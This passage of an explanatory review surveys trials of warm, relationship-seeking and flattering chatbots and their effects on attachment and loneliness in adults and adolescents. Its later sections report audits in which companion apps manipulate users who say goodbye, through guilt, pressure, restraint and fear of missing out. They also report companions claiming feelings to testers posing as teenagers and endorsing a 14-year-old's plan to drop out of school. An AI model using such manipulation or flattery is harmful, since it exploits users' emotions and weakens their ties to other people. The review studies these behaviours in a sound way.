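Since stated feelings can mislead, the team also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye. People in the month-long trial were twice as likely to do so as people in the single-session trial, but they had not been randomly assigned to one trial or the other. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

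Kirk and colleagues also found that separation distress rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The increase was about 9 points when they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

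"Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the main classification uses only the direction in which a person's ratings moved. Someone whose sadness rose slightly in the last week while the novelty wore off would qualify, even if she could stop easily and her life was otherwise unaffected. The trial is good evidence that relationship-seeking increases attachment, but it did not measure difficulty cutting down.

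### Attachment without a change in health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, emotional health and social health. Participants assigned to relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) on emotional health and 0.04 on social health. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

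After four weeks, people who used a warm chatbot had about the same emotional health as people who used a cold one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.05, so a sizeable average effect in either direction is unlikely. People's mood after each conversation was slightly better with the warm versions, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage also faded.

People who spent the month discussing personal problems ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group had improved and the personal group had not changed. Emotional conversations may therefore have kept people from improving rather than directly harmed them, though the comparison with the one-session group is between trials and not randomized.

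Giving the chatbot memory made little difference to attachment. People felt the relationship-seeking versions were more personalized even when the chatbot had no memory. The memory consisted of summaries of at most a month of short conversations, so the result may not apply to a companion that someone has talked to for a year.

### Why a moderate dose matters

Engagement, attachment, the sense that the chatbot was a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A company that adjusted this trait until users were happiest would probably settle near the level that also produced the most attachment, even if no one intended to foster attachment.

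Mainstream chatbots may already be close to that dose. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test messages to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and used GPT-4.1 to score the replies for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about λ = 0.28. The survey predates the models of 2026, relies on scores from a language model and does not show why those scores rose. Most of the models tested were also general-purpose, and a companion app may add a persona that makes the same model much warmer.

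Companies commonly train models on ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that such early ratings overestimate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot a few weeks later. A company that wanted only to please its users over the long run would therefore have reason to choose a less warm chatbot than the early ratings suggest.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

An earlier trial compared voice with text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions and one of three kinds of conversation:

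| | Options |
|---|---|
| Version | Text; a voice with a neutral, professional manner; a voice with a more engaging manner |
| Conversation | Personal questions; practical questions; any topic the person chose |

The trial had nine groups of about 109 people each. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of the chatbot version or the kind of conversation on any of these four outcomes.

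That result offers limited reassurance, because the versions did not form a clear scale from cold to warm. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in conversations from the same trial, and found that the text version gave more of them than even the engaging voice. In addition, fewer than 40% of the 2,539 participants recruited completed the study.

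Phang and colleagues reported some benefits of voice, including less loneliness and less emotional dependence, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment can mislead because a chatbot's design may affect how long people use it. If an engaging voice harmed people by keeping them talking, comparing people with equal hours of use would hide that harm. The main result in the revised paper by Fang and colleagues is that there were no significant effects.

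In both papers, people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier, had less contact with others and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that these associations were small.

These associations do not show that heavy use caused the problems. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum. A man whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, might have more empty evenings, talk to ChatGPT for longer and report more loneliness at the end, but he would have been lonely without it. Heavy use may also increase loneliness at the same time as loneliness increases use. 404 Media reports that in a year-long survey of more than 2,000 people, chatbot use weakly predicted later isolation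 and isolation weakly predicted later use. To isolate the effect of time spent, a trial would have to assign the hours at random.

The tenth of participants who used the chatbot most were assigned to the engaging voice with a free choice of topic more often than to any other condition, which suggests that design does influence the amount of use. But this group included fewer than 100 people, and Phang and colleagues do not present the pattern as a test.

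On average, participants became less lonely and socialized less over the four weeks. Because the trial also had no group without a chatbot, either change could have come from the season, from taking part in a study or from ChatGPT.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside the trial

Phang and colleagues also examined how people used ChatGPT in ordinary life. They used classifiers to analyze more than three million conversations without any human reading them, and 4,076 users answered a short survey. They focused on heavy users of the voice mode, meaning anyone who was among its top 1,000 users on at least one day, and followed about 6,000 of them for up to three months.

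Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed the emotional cues that the classifiers looked for. Most types of cue appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed a cue in more than half of their conversations. Most people's emotional use stayed level or declined over time, but it increased for a small number. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the increase.

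The survey includes only people who chose to answer, the classifiers make mistakes, and OpenAI was studying its own product. But the company had access to far more real conversations than outsiders do. If emotional use is concentrated in a few people, any dependence probably is too, and a trial that compares group averages can easily miss it.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 people who completed the study answered four surveys and gave two interviews.

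The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with one's friendships, family ties and place in a community) or in how they thought the daily task affected their relationships. However, with fewer than 80 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only moderate or large effects. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end. This could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to seek out people or that it left them wanting more company. The survey had no question about whose company they wanted.

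The study's other main finding concerns anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to something nonhuman. People who wanted more company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives (0.52), which they mostly described as good. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the desire for company leads people to humanize the chatbot, which in turn lets it affect their relationships. In their statistical model, anthropomorphism accounts for 57% of the link between the desire for company and the reported effects.

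The chain is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, because people were randomly assigned to use Replika but not to find it more or less humanlike. Someone who was enjoying the chatbot might rate it as both more humanlike and more helpful. On the separate questionnaire about social health, people who humanized Replika more did no better or worse than others. The trial by Kirk and colleagues fills part of this gap because it randomly varied the chatbot's behaviour. Relationship-seeking behaviour increased how much people saw the chatbot as a friend by 14 points and how conscious AI seemed to them by 11 points. Design can therefore increase anthropomorphism, though that trial found no measurable change in health.

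Four weeks after the Replika trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued their daily task. Sixty-five people in each group replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app for at least some time after the study, while 40 (62%) in the other group had kept playing the word games. This is evidence against the idea that a companion app makes most people who try it dependent. It is much weaker evidence about people who download one because they are lonely, since these participants had joined a paid study rather than looked for a companion.

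### Three weeks of flattery

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, flattery and warmth rose together. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied flattery while giving every chatbot the same instructions on tone and style. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, often unwise ones such as neglecting sleep.

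Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of flattery after a single encounter. In a longer trial, people with a flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and their inclination to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with a neutral chatbot. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social contacts (5.51 points against 5.70), but it spent just as much time with other people. The chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing.

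Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction with human company to people comparing it with the chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by those around them, and the smaller this gap, the less satisfied they were with human company. The statistical analysis supports this explanation but does not prove it. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. And because the difference is between two chatbots, the flattering one may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

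In a separate experiment, 500 participants had short conversations with all three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They chose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, not because its advice was more useful. Letting users choose their favourite style would therefore not remove the problem.

### Short-term relief of loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of benefit. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing brought no relief. Participants underestimated how much the companion would help. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness over a week. Whether people felt heard was the most important factor, ahead of how well the chatbot performed.

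These results matter because even an hour of relief is worth having for a lonely person. They also suggest that a product can be attractive because it helps. Participants in the flattery trial also valued feeling heard, so a chatbot that gives people this feeling may relieve their loneliness at first and later make their friends seem less understanding.

In a later trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to text an unfamiliar student, chat with a supportive AI friend or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a press release from the University of British Columbia (UBC). The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students felt less negative after using it. It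 expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need the chance to give support as well as receive it.

The comparison with human partners was somewhat uneven. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the students had met their partners briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This might explain why texting a person did better than the chatbot, but not why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal.

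Much of the disagreement probably comes from when loneliness was measured. A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without making a person less lonely in general. Most of the positive results concern how lonely people feel around the time of a conversation, while the student trial used a general loneliness questionnaire before the study and on day 15.

### How the trials compare

| Trial | Amount of use | Compared with | Main results |
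|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same chatbot | More attachment, no difference in health |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | Other versions and topics | No significant differences between conditions |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 3 weeks | Word games | No difference in loneliness or social health |
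| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Neutral and challenging chatbots, or none | Less satisfaction with social contact, no difference in emotional wellbeing |
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session, or one week | Another person, YouTube or no activity | Less loneliness in the short term |
| Student trial reported by UBC | Daily for 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | Better mood, no added relief of loneliness |

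The trials' results are more consistent than their titles suggest. Talking with a warm or supportive chatbot often makes people feel better at the time, but no trial lasting two weeks or more found that such a chatbot improved health or loneliness more than the alternatives did, or that it made the average participant ill. The chatbot's design changed how people regarded it, how much they would miss it and, in the flattery trial, how satisfied they were with other people.

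Participants used the chatbots for five or ten minutes a day, far less than the hour or more that the advertising vendor Liftoff cites for Character.AI. Researchers could not ethically assign anyone to use a chatbot for three hours a night. Most of the trials also tested general-purpose models, without the characters and open-ended stories of a companion app.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few users. Suppose a chatbot lowered emotional health by a full standard deviation, a severe effect, in 2% of users and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little to detect even in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

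None of these teams trained a chatbot on retention and then followed its users' health. Kirk and colleagues chose which trait to vary, Fang and Ibrahim and their colleagues wrote instructions for their chatbots, and Guingrich and Graziano used a finished product whose training they did not control. Chai and Meta did optimize chatbots for engagement, but published results only on how much people used them. Researchers have therefore studied engagement training and users' health on different chatbots, and nobody has yet shown that training for retention produces the kind of relationship-seeking that raised attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

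## Experiments with adolescents, and whether adult results carry over

Few experiments have involved people under 18, and most of those were brief. The closest counterpart to the adult trials of relationship-seeking is *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), a study of first impressions. It compared how young adolescents reacted to a warm, personal chatbot and to one that was open about being a machine.

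### Two ways of answering a student

The researchers recruited 284 parent-child pairs in the United States through an online research platform. The children were 11 to 15 years old, and 58% had already used a companion app. Each child read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. No participant talked to a chatbot during the experiment.

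In the relational version, the chatbot speaks in the first person, expresses sympathy and promises support ("I'm always here to listen to you, anytime"). In the transparent version, it mentions that AI has no feelings and describes what many students experience. Both versions are kind and encourage the student to raise the problem with the group. After each conversation, the children rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

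| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Humanlike | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style changes how adolescents feel about a chatbot but not how helpful they find it. The second claim is shaky, because the gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.082). The study therefore does not establish that a chatbot would seem just as helpful without the relational style.

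Of the 253 children who preferred one style or liked both equally, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both. Another 27 did not want to talk to either, and four were unsure, so about 60% of the whole sample preferred the relational style. A smaller majority of parents, 53.4% of those who gave a clear answer, also favoured the relational chatbot, while 28.8% favoured the transparent one. This comparison does not show that adolescents are more susceptible than adults, because the parents were choosing for their child. Parents also rated both chatbots, but the paper analyses only the children's ratings.

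Children who preferred the relational style tended to have more anxiety and stress and poorer relationships. On scales where the average for young people is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, anxiety averaged 51.3 among children who preferred the relational style and 44.9 among those who preferred the transparent one. Stress averaged 55.8 in the first group and 51.6 in the second, and parent-reported quality of family relationships averaged 46.6 and 51.9. Peer relationships were about four points worse among children who preferred the relational style than among those who liked both equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ significantly, and the link with stress weakened when the researchers adjusted for AI use and diagnoses.

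The children who preferred the relational chatbot had an anxiety score of 51.3, which is almost exactly average, and most of them were not particularly anxious. The group that chose the transparent chatbot was the unusual one. It was calmer than most young people and included only about 35 children. Kim and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difference as a sign that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents.

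The experiment cannot show whether either style causes dependence, because dependence develops only with repeated use and these children spent a few minutes reading about another student. First impressions may fade, as adults' enjoyment of warm chatbots did in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two transcripts also differed in several ways. The transparent chatbot never uses "I", and its sentences are rather stiff, so some children may have disliked the writing more than the honesty.

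### Wellbeing chatbots tried with young people

Most other experiments with minors tested chatbots that researchers or health companies built to help users. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, pooled randomized trials with "adolescents and young adults" and found small to moderate benefits. But their age range centred on 15 to 39, so the result is weak evidence about minors.

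The studies that enrolled minors are small or incomplete. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a review, describes a one-week study of REALbot, a chatbot for rural LGBTQ+ people aged 14 to 19. Its 20 participants liked the chatbot, but their isolation and depressive symptoms did not change significantly, and the study had no comparison group. In Japan, researchers randomly assigned young people on psychiatric waiting lists either to use emol, an app that draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, or to go without it. They ended the trial early, and *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* discusses the difficulty of engaging adolescents. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) compared two versions of a support chatbot among 90 people, the youngest aged 17, who cared for a relative or friend. Participants rated the chatbot after a conversation, so the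 study captured only first impressions.

Unlike critics of companion apps, the designers of these projects want adolescents to trust the chatbot and keep using it. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (Charles, Sauer and colleagues, 2026), for example, evaluated a prototype by how much users trusted it. A trial that counts trust and frequent use as success will not detect dependence unless it also measures distress and loss of control.

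### Why adolescents might be more susceptible

The claim that adolescents are more susceptible combines the ideas that they may become dependent more easily and that the same dependence may do them more harm. The usual arguments support one or the other, and the evidence behind them varies.

Adolescents' sensitivity to peers is a reason to expect them to develop dependence more easily than adults. A chatbot that always welcomes a teenager may be especially attractive at an age when exclusion hurts most. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), lists this sensitivity among the reasons for concern. Kim and colleagues found a link between poorer relationships and a preference for the relational style, which fits this argument. But they also cite research in which adults who turned to AI companions often had smaller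 social networks, so the pattern is not limited to adolescents.

Adolescents' self-control is also still developing. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Stanford News (2025) that simulated intimacy is especially potent for young people because their prefrontal cortex, a brain region important for impulse control and emotional regulation, has not matured. She is inferring this from general brain development. More direct evidence comes from a survey that Nagata and colleagues cite, in which adolescents with weaker inhibition, emotional control and planning were more likely to use generative AI. But the survey was about schoolwork and compared adolescents only with one another. In an experiment the review also describes, adolescents took more risks when a virtual character encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. This shows that virtual characters can influence adolescents, but not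 that they influence adults less.

The argument from identity is mostly theoretical. Adolescents are working out who they are, and Nagata and colleagues suggest that relying on a chatbot for this could replace conversations in which friends and adults challenge their ideas. For instance, a flattering chatbot might agree with a 14-year-old that nobody at school will ever like him, whereas a friend would have disputed it.

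Limited experience of relationships matters mainly for how much harm dependence does. A researcher named Ha told ASU News (*AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026) that people learn relationship skills in their teens through emotionally charged interactions with friends, partners and family. An adult who withdraws into a companion app for a year may neglect skills she already has, whereas a teenager may miss the chance to learn them. This is plausible, but testing it would take years, and no experiment has followed adolescents for that long.

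Inexperience could also make it harder to recognize simulated feeling. Kim and colleagues cite *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025), a study of Snapchat's My AI chatbot, as evidence that adolescents under 15 sometimes describe chatbots as friends, much like their human friends. In Kim and colleagues' own sample, however, age was unrelated to how humanlike participants found the chatbots. Younger participants trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones did, but they also liked the transparent chatbot more and found it more helpful, so they may have rated chatbots more generously in general.

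Nagata and colleagues add that mental disorders most often begin at about 14 and a half. Even if adolescents were no more susceptible than adults on average, many would encounter these products as a first episode of mental illness was beginning.

### Reasons to doubt it

Many adolescents treat the characters as toys or story material. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, covers fun and self-discovery as well as emotional comfort. In Childmags' *How do teens really use AI companions?*, researchers describe creative and playful experiments and say that Character.AI's ban on minors has ended these too. Someone who writes a villain's lines and then deletes the character may feel no bond with it. But play does not fully protect against dependence, since a person can know that a character is fictional and still find it hard to stop.

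Adolescents may also lose interest quickly. The REALbot participants sent a median of 30 messages in a week, and the Japanese trial had trouble engaging its patients. Both results concern health tools, which compete with far more entertaining apps. Among adults, fewer people kept using Replika after a trial than kept playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* treats this as a reason not to assume that companions are inherently addictive. Nobody has run the equivalent comparison with teenagers who chose a companion app for themselves.

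School and family life give most adolescents more daily human contact than many adults have. *Teens are increasingly turning to AI companions*, in The Reporter for Kids, describes a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which a sizable minority (one in five) spent at least as much time with an AI companion as with real friends. Contact is also a poor measure of support, because a student can be lonely in a classroom if others ignore them.

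These objections are good reasons not to assume that the average adolescent is at high risk, but much weaker reasons to rule out serious dependence in a minority who get little of the protection from family or school that the argument depends on.

### What the adult trials say about age

Neither of the two largest month-long trials of chatbot design shows whether adult results carry over to adolescents. Kirk and colleagues enrolled only people aged 18 or over. Their results held up when they adjusted for age, but their main results do not show whether warm chatbots affected younger adults more. Younger participants were more likely to have used AI for company before the trial, with the odds falling by about 2% for each additional year of age, or by roughly a third over 20 years. This does not show how strongly AI companionship affects them.

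The average participant in the MIT and OpenAI trial was almost 40. An early version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that older participants were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot at the end of the trial, after adjustment for their starting scores. This contradicts a simple rule that younger people are more susceptible. But the finding was exploratory and came from adults, and a trend between the ages of 25 and 60 may not extend to 14-year-olds.

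A proper test would give adolescents and adults the same chatbots and compare the effect of the design in each group. If a warm chatbot raised distress at parting by 6 points in both 15-year-olds and 40-year-olds, the two groups would be equally susceptible to warmth, even if the teenagers scored higher with every version. No experiment described here made this comparison. The adult trials are good evidence that design can increase attachment in people generally, and it would be surprising if adolescents were unaffected. The size of the effect in adolescents and its consequences for their health remain unknown.

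### Experiments that remain possible

It would be unethical to test this directly by giving some adolescents a chatbot built to make them dependent. The researchers would be trying to cause the harm they measure, in children who stand to gain nothing from it. A parent can give permission and a child can agree, but neither can easily judge the risk of an attachment that has not yet formed. The most vulnerable adolescents would be the most informative to study, but they would also have the most to lose.

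Kirk and colleagues took precautions even with consenting adults. Participants could press a button to end a conversation and alert the team, and they received weekly educational material and a long debriefing at the end. They used the button only for technical problems. The same precautions would be less adequate for a 13-year-old, who may not recognize that anything is wrong.

A safer design is to have adolescents who already use a companion stop for a while. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (by 0.10 on the study's measure) and increased the time people spent socializing. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI. Some had asked other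 people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to companions, but the same method would work for studying them.

Researchers could switch off only one feature, such as notifications or the chatbot's pleas to stay, for a randomly chosen group of adolescents. They could then measure sleep, time with friends and how hard the adolescents find it to stop using the app. Such a trial would need care, since losing a valued feature can itself cause distress. It could also underestimate the feature's harm, because switching it off may not undo an attachment that has already formed.

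Companies could also randomise when users receive a safeguard. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised that it would behave less like a friend. A company launching such a mode could turn it on for a randomly chosen half of its young users a month before the rest. Those still waiting would serve as a comparison group, and everyone would eventually receive the protection. Someone would first have to check that the safeguard works. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and found that some protections had become worse. A colder manner may also have drawbacks. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of the adults who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, about five times the share with any other version.

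Some questions can be studied without young participants. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote profiles of troubled teenagers, and a language model played them in chatbot conversations of up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot suggested outside help or set a limit, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the simulated teenager, such as accepting the limit or pushing back. This method can show whether a chatbot keeps to its suggestion or limit when a teenager resists, without exposing a child to harmful replies. But a simulated teenager cannot become attached, so only studies of real adolescents can measure dependence.

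## Audits of the companion apps themselves

Anyone can audit a companion app by opening an account and recording the replies. This tests the product as people use it, with its characters, filters and notifications. The most systematic audit examines what companions do when a user tries to leave.

### How companions respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. De Freitas's earlier experiments found that companions can relieve loneliness. Since users can just close the app, the researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% did, depending on the data set, while the paper's latest version, from October 2025, reports nearly a quarter of users across three apps. According to the Gazette,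 the share rose above half on some apps after long conversations, so people who have just had one are the most likely to say goodbye and see how the chatbot responds.

The team audited six apps. GPT, OpenAI's language model, played the user. It exchanged four casual messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's next reply and repeated the procedure 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. The paper calls these 1,200 farewells "real", although GPT sent them rather than human users. Two authors independently coded each reply and agreed in nearly every case.

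They found six tactics. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
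| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a new selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on with the conversation | 3% |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, used none.

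The latest version of the paper gives an average of 37.4% for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Some press reports and other versions of the paper give figures of up to 43%. The closing discussion in the latest version still contains the phrase "nearly half", which is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The headline rate covers very different replies. The most common tactic was a reply like "leaving already?", which a human friend might well say. Restraint and claims of being hurt are harder to defend. Together they appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies, which is still a lot after only four messages.

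### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The team then tested whether these replies keep people talking. In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42 chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Participants earned more pay if they stayed longer, but they did not know this.

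In another experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using a companion app, read one of these farewells and rated how they would react. The table combines results from the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) | Intention to criticize it to others (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
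| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Hurt by the user's leaving | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

Every tactic prolonged the conversation. The paper's best-known result, that manipulation increased messages after the goodbye by up to 14 times, is for the tactic that appealed to fear of missing out. The multiple is so large mainly because people who received the neutral reply sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half of conversation.

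Part of that gap may be due to ordinary conversational habits. In the neutral reply, the chatbot wished people a peaceful day, which ends the exchange, whereas in the fear-of-missing-out reply it said it had "one more thing" to say, and most people would ask what it was. No group received a friendly question without pressure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of giving people something to answer.

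Participants also rated how they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of fear of missing out. Anger led people to send more messages and write more words, but not to stay longer, perhaps because they were sending short protests. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the extra use. Curiosity and enjoyment were closely correlated, so they are hard to separate, but in a further experiment with 1,160 adults, fear of missing out raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. Fear of missing out worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

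The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% of participants replied politely. One participant, whom the chatbot had tried to restrain, suggested talking again after eight that evening. People seem to be as polite to a chatbot as they would be to a person, even when its replies are rude.

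These results may not hold for adolescents, because every participant was an adult. The participants also had no history with Jessie, and the team acknowledges that guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same character for months.

### What manipulation costs the company

Replies in which the chatbot restrained the user or claimed to be hurt made people much more inclined to quit the app, criticize it and hold the company legally liable. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of the farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and compared it to former partners. A company that wants to retain users therefore has a reason to remove such replies.

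Fear of missing out was the most effective tactic, yet it did not significantly increase people's intention to quit, complain or blame the company. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. Participants did rate the reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, so they noticed it to some extent. According to a 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity has less influence on people who perceive an intent to manipulate them.

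Commercial pressure might therefore lead companies to drop the cruder tactics and keep the subtle one. However, the estimates of how many users these tactics drive away come from people who imagined using an app, and nobody has yet shown that real users quit because of a needy farewell.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, ran an audit with Stanford's Brainstorm lab in early 2025 that, unlike the farewell audit, tried to imitate adolescents. Investigators posed as teenagers on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). The Markup (2025) reports that the assessment also covered Snapchat's chatbot.

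Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI describes test accounts modelled on users aged 14, 17 and 21. The testers, advised by two Stanford specialists, looked for types of harm that earlier research had identified, including manipulation and control. The assessment gives examples of harmful replies but does not measure how often they occur, and it does not give the number of accounts or hours of testing.

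The most systematic finding was that every test account had several exchanges in which a companion claimed to be real, to have feelings or to do human things, although companions also often stated that they were not human. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked whether a companion ever dreamed about them, it replied that it did, "quite often". A disclaimer at the bottom of each chat warned that the character was AI, but the testers stopped noticing it.

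Other companions failed to protect users' ties to school and other people. One supported a supposed 14-year-old's decision to drop out of school. Another, talking with a user who showed signs of mania, responded enthusiastically to the idea of a camping trip away from people.

Character.AI replied that it cared deeply about users' safety and had recently introduced protections for teenagers. Nomi and Replika said their apps were for adults only. Egypt Independent reported that Replika's chief executive acknowledged that some users try to get past its age restrictions, and that Nomi's chief executive supported stronger age checks if they preserved privacy. The testers had found it easy to get past both companies' restrictions, so a ban on minors in the terms of service is little evidence of who uses an app.

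### Fifty hours on Character.AI

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports an audit by ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group, working with another, the Heat Initiative. Adult researchers created five accounts for fictional children aged 12 to 15 and chose ten characters to suit each child's interests. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, then held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that gave the fullest replies. They logged 669 harmful replies in about 50 hours, and the report includes examples.

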